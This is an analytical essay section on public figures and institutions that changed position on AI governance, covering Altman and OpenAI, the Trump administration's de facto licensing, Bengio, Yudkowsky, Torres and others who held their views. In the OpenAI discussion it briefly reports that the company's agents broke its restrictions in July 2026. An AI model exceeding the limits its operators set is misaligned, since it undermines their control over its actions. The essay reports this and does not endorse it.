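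Even this experiment might miss slower changes. A person could read one article, keep the same view of regulators for a year, and then start to trust them after watching them handle a real AI incident well. Researchers would need repeated interviews like those described earlier, preferably in several countries, to detect such a change.

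## Who has changed position on AI governance, and why?

Public figures leave dated records of their views, which can show slow changes that an experiment would miss. Most of those who have changed position on AI governance seem to have revised their estimate of the danger or come to favour a different policy, while keeping their general view of states and companies. The clearest change in basic outlook was that of a left-wing critic of the industry, and new evidence about AI played little part in it.

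### What counts as a change

To show that someone has changed position, we need two dated statements on the same question and the person's own explanation for the change. People often don't check that the question is the same. For example, Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, but SB 53 was a much weaker law, so those two decisions alone don't show that he changed position.

A person's own explanation for changing position is worth considering, but people misremember their reasons and prefer flattering ones. The table lists four possible causes and what we would expect to see if each were the main one.

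| Cause | When the change should come | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence about AI | Soon after the evidence appears, whoever is in power | People with nothing to gain move the same way |
| Change of office | Soon after an election or appointment | The person moves back when power changes hands again |
| Commercial interest | When the company's situation changes | Executives in a similar situation move too |
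| Coalition pressure | After allies or donors move | The person adopts the allies' reasons |

A person can change position for several reasons at once. To tell whether a prior changed, we also have to look at their views on other subjects, such as drug regulation.

### Sam Altman and OpenAI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his first step would be to set up a federal agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. The agency could also revoke licences. Arkansas Online's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules* adds that he wanted models to pass tests before release.

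Two years later Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to copy Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). The question was loaded, and someone could consistently want licences for a few giant models and still reject what Cruz described. But in June 2026 Altman reversed his earlier position by urging Congress to reject any requirement for federal sign-off before a launch, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department instead.

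Altman explained his change of position when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said it wasn't, but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He also complained that Europeans had to wait for OpenAI's new products because of a long process before release. If this is the real reason, he changed his position because of what he learned about regulation rather than about AI. In the earlier example, this means he came to expect more harm from licensing, whatever he thought of p, the risk of catastrophe without it.

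The timing suggests other causes. AI was much more capable in 2025 than in 2023, which should have strengthened the case for oversight, but Donald Trump had also replaced Joe Biden as president. Axios (2025) observed in March 2025 that the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. The same month, OpenAI's advice to the White House, signed by Lehane (2025), opened by quoting one of Trump's orders. Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

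Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed Altman's licensing proposal in 2023, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). At the 2025 hearing, he sat on the same panel as Altman and also warned against pre-approval. Both men may have learned the same lesson about regulation, but a new US president and a shared commercial interest are simpler explanations, especially since Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

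In 2026 OpenAI moved partway back toward its earlier position. In early June it published a plan for a federal framework, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026), which included a compulsory government evaluation before a model's release. But as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out, the evaluators couldn't block a model, and a company could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline.

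On 9 September Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) described this as a reversal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), he wrote that "the recent jump in capabilities" had led the company to support some state bills it hadn't endorsed before. Six days later OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work.

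OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 22 November. He proposed that companies agree not to exceed shared limits until researchers got better at understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Altman endorsed the idea. But Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026).

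None of this restores the licence Altman proposed in 2023, because a company still wouldn't need government permission to release a model. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment checks before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane's post describes such a check as one OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra.

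New evidence explains the changes of position in 2026 better than those in 2025. OpenAI's agents had broken the company's restrictions in July, and Pachocki warned that AI might begin to speed up its own development in 2027. But the politics were changing too. Two days before the midterms, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that Lehane's team had been stockpiling proposals since August to release as soon as the election was over. They expected Washington to become harsher on AI companies. Lehane told them that OpenAI was acting urgently because AI capabilities were advancing rapidly.

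Some positions changed before the election campaign. By mid-July OpenAI had endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes OpenAI's work in the states as a backup plan, adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wants to override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*.

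Altman's policy position has therefore changed twice, both times towards what the people in power, or about to take power, probably wanted. New evidence probably contributed to the second change. We can infer little about his prior beliefs about government from either change, since he has praised and criticised regulation without setting out a general view of the state. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions instead of regulating their companies. This is a fair warning, because a binding law would apply to OpenAI whatever Altman believed.

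### The Trump administration and de facto licensing

Trump promised to repeal Biden's order on AI safety and did so in January 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The process was voluntary, and the order said it authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

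Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both until 1 July. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export, which is probably why the controls affected American users too.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. Officials finished a framework for future models in early August but didn't publish it.

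The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none would on its own. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else may use it. OpenAI could in theory have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

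The label isn't a perfect fit. Anthropic's models were already public, so the June action was more like a product recall than a refused licence. Neither company tested whether it could refuse a request made before release. Still, a company would be reckless not to ask before its next launch, so asking first works much like a legal requirement.

The Center, a liberal think tank, objects mainly to unchecked power, especially Trump's. It fears that an administration could secretly give its own party's campaign early access to a model, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. But it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider giving presidents a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review.

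On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post, he said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies (Boudreaux, 2026, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*). The first remark looked like a return to his original position, three months after his administration had taken two models off the market. But the post and the export controls are consistent if he thinks the president should control AI as he sees fit, without rules from Congress. A libertarian who distrusts the state would reject that view as firmly as they would reject licensing.

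Mythos is the most likely cause of the new policy, since the order followed it within two months. The main alternative explanation is a dispute with the Defense Department, which had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to have it declared a supply chain risk. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, but the government also held back OpenAI's model for 12, which it had no reason to do if it only wanted to punish Anthropic. The dispute may explain why Anthropic got the harsher treatment. The administration seems to have raised its estimate of the danger, and it changed its policy, but it didn't need to change how much confidence it had in presidential power.

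### Yoshua Bengio

In January 2016 Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that people were greatly overestimating progress in AI. He considered fears of dangerously intelligent machines premature. In March 2023 he signed the call for a six-month pause, and that July he urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI quickly and to work with other countries. He explained that year that he had once expected human-level AI to take 20 to 100 years, but that after ChatGPT he thought 5 to 20 years more likely.

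Bengio had trusted governments and treaties to control technology well before this. In 2017 he joined other researchers in asking Canada's prime minister to support an international ban on autonomous weapons, and he helped draw up the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, published in 2018. When his estimate of the danger rose, he began to support stronger rules of the kind he already believed in. Someone like Colin in the earlier example might have responded to the same new estimate by asking for something quite different.

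The other possible causes explain little of Bengio's change of position. He held no political office, and he signed the pause letter before his best-known ally, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google and began warning the public, so he wasn't following Hinton. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit that needs donors who share his fears, but he founded it two years after changing his mind. By his own account, he had resisted the conclusion because it reflected badly on his life's work.

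### A libertarian who came to want a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, has moved much further than Dean Ball, who may be the best-known free-market writer to make an exception for AI. Yudkowsky has called himself a small-l libertarian. In a 2008 book chapter, he dismissed as unworkable any strategy that required everyone in the world to hold back, and preferred a plan that one careful group could carry out alone. In March 2023, he called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wanted countries to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

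In January 2024, MIRI explained why it had turned towards policy. Its leaders thought research on controlling AI had gone too slowly to succeed in time, and the public's reaction to ChatGPT had made government action seem more achievable than they had expected.

Yudkowsky changed position because he had lost confidence in the alternative to a ban. A new belief that AI was dangerous can't be the main reason, since he had feared extinction for about two decades by then.

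Yudkowsky probably still distrusts regulators. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, he blamed American drug regulation for keeping a safer feeding formula from sick infants, and his argument for a halt doesn't depend on drug regulators having improved. The 2008 chapter is the closest evidence of his earlier views on worldwide cooperation, and it was pessimistic. He now asks governments for something he once thought they couldn't deliver, because he thinks everything else will fail.

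Self-interest is a weak explanation for his change of position. The campaign for a ban has brought him readers and attention, but it also meant admitting that his institute's main research programme had not worked.

### A critic who changed outlook first

In a 2018 book chapter, Émile Torres argued that new technologies were giving small groups the power to do enormous damage and that states were losing the ability to stop them. Torres saw a world government run by a friendly superintelligence as the only plausible solution. In a 2024 paper on AGI and eugenics, Torres and Timnit Gebru argued that nobody should be trying to build AGI.

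In an earlier book, Torres had defended longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority. By 2021, Torres had come to believe that people could use it to excuse terrible harm to the living for the sake of a vast imagined future, and attacked it on those grounds in essays for *Current Affairs*, a left-wing magazine, and *Aeon*.

Torres is the strongest case of a changed prior, although that prior was moral and only partly about whom to trust with power. The change also ran in the opposite direction from the usual story. The essays appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and Torres's outlook changed before Torres's position on AGI did. Torres gained new allies and a bigger audience on the left, which may have strengthened the new view, but most of them came after the change.

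### People who stayed where they were

In March 2023, Tyler Cowen, a free-market economist at George Mason University, argued against pausing AI development, partly because he thought nobody could predict where AI would lead. In April 2025 he said that OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI. This was a bolder claim about AI's abilities than many people who fear AI accept, but he did not come to support slowing it down.

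The economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In 2023 Hanson still thought this very unlikely. In keeping with his preference for markets over regulators, he proposed making developers strictly liable for such an event and requiring them to carry insurance.

Yann LeCun has not changed his position either. His opposition to SB 1047 matched the interests of Meta, his employer at the time. He left Meta in late 2025 and continued to dismiss fears that AI could cause human extinction, so his job probably wasn't the main reason for his view, although he then started his own AI company.

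People who change their minds in public are also an unrepresentative sample. Journalists and congressional committees are more interested in a scientist who now fears his own invention than in one who has said the same thing since 2016. Suppose 1,000 writers see the same evidence, and 30 become more worried about AI while another 30 become less worried. If journalists report on two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second, readers will hear about 20 people who became more worried and 10 who became less worried, but nothing about the 940 whose views stayed the same.

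The cases here have a similar bias because they are all well documented. It would be fairer to choose a list of people before knowing what became of them, such as the three witnesses at the May 2023 hearing where Altman proposed licensing. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of creating a new agency, and IBM campaigned against licensing later that year. Gary Marcus wanted an AI regulator and still supported one in 2026. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, he attacked Altman's reversal. Marcus had seen the same advances in AI and the same change of president as Altman, but he did not run an AI company under either administration.
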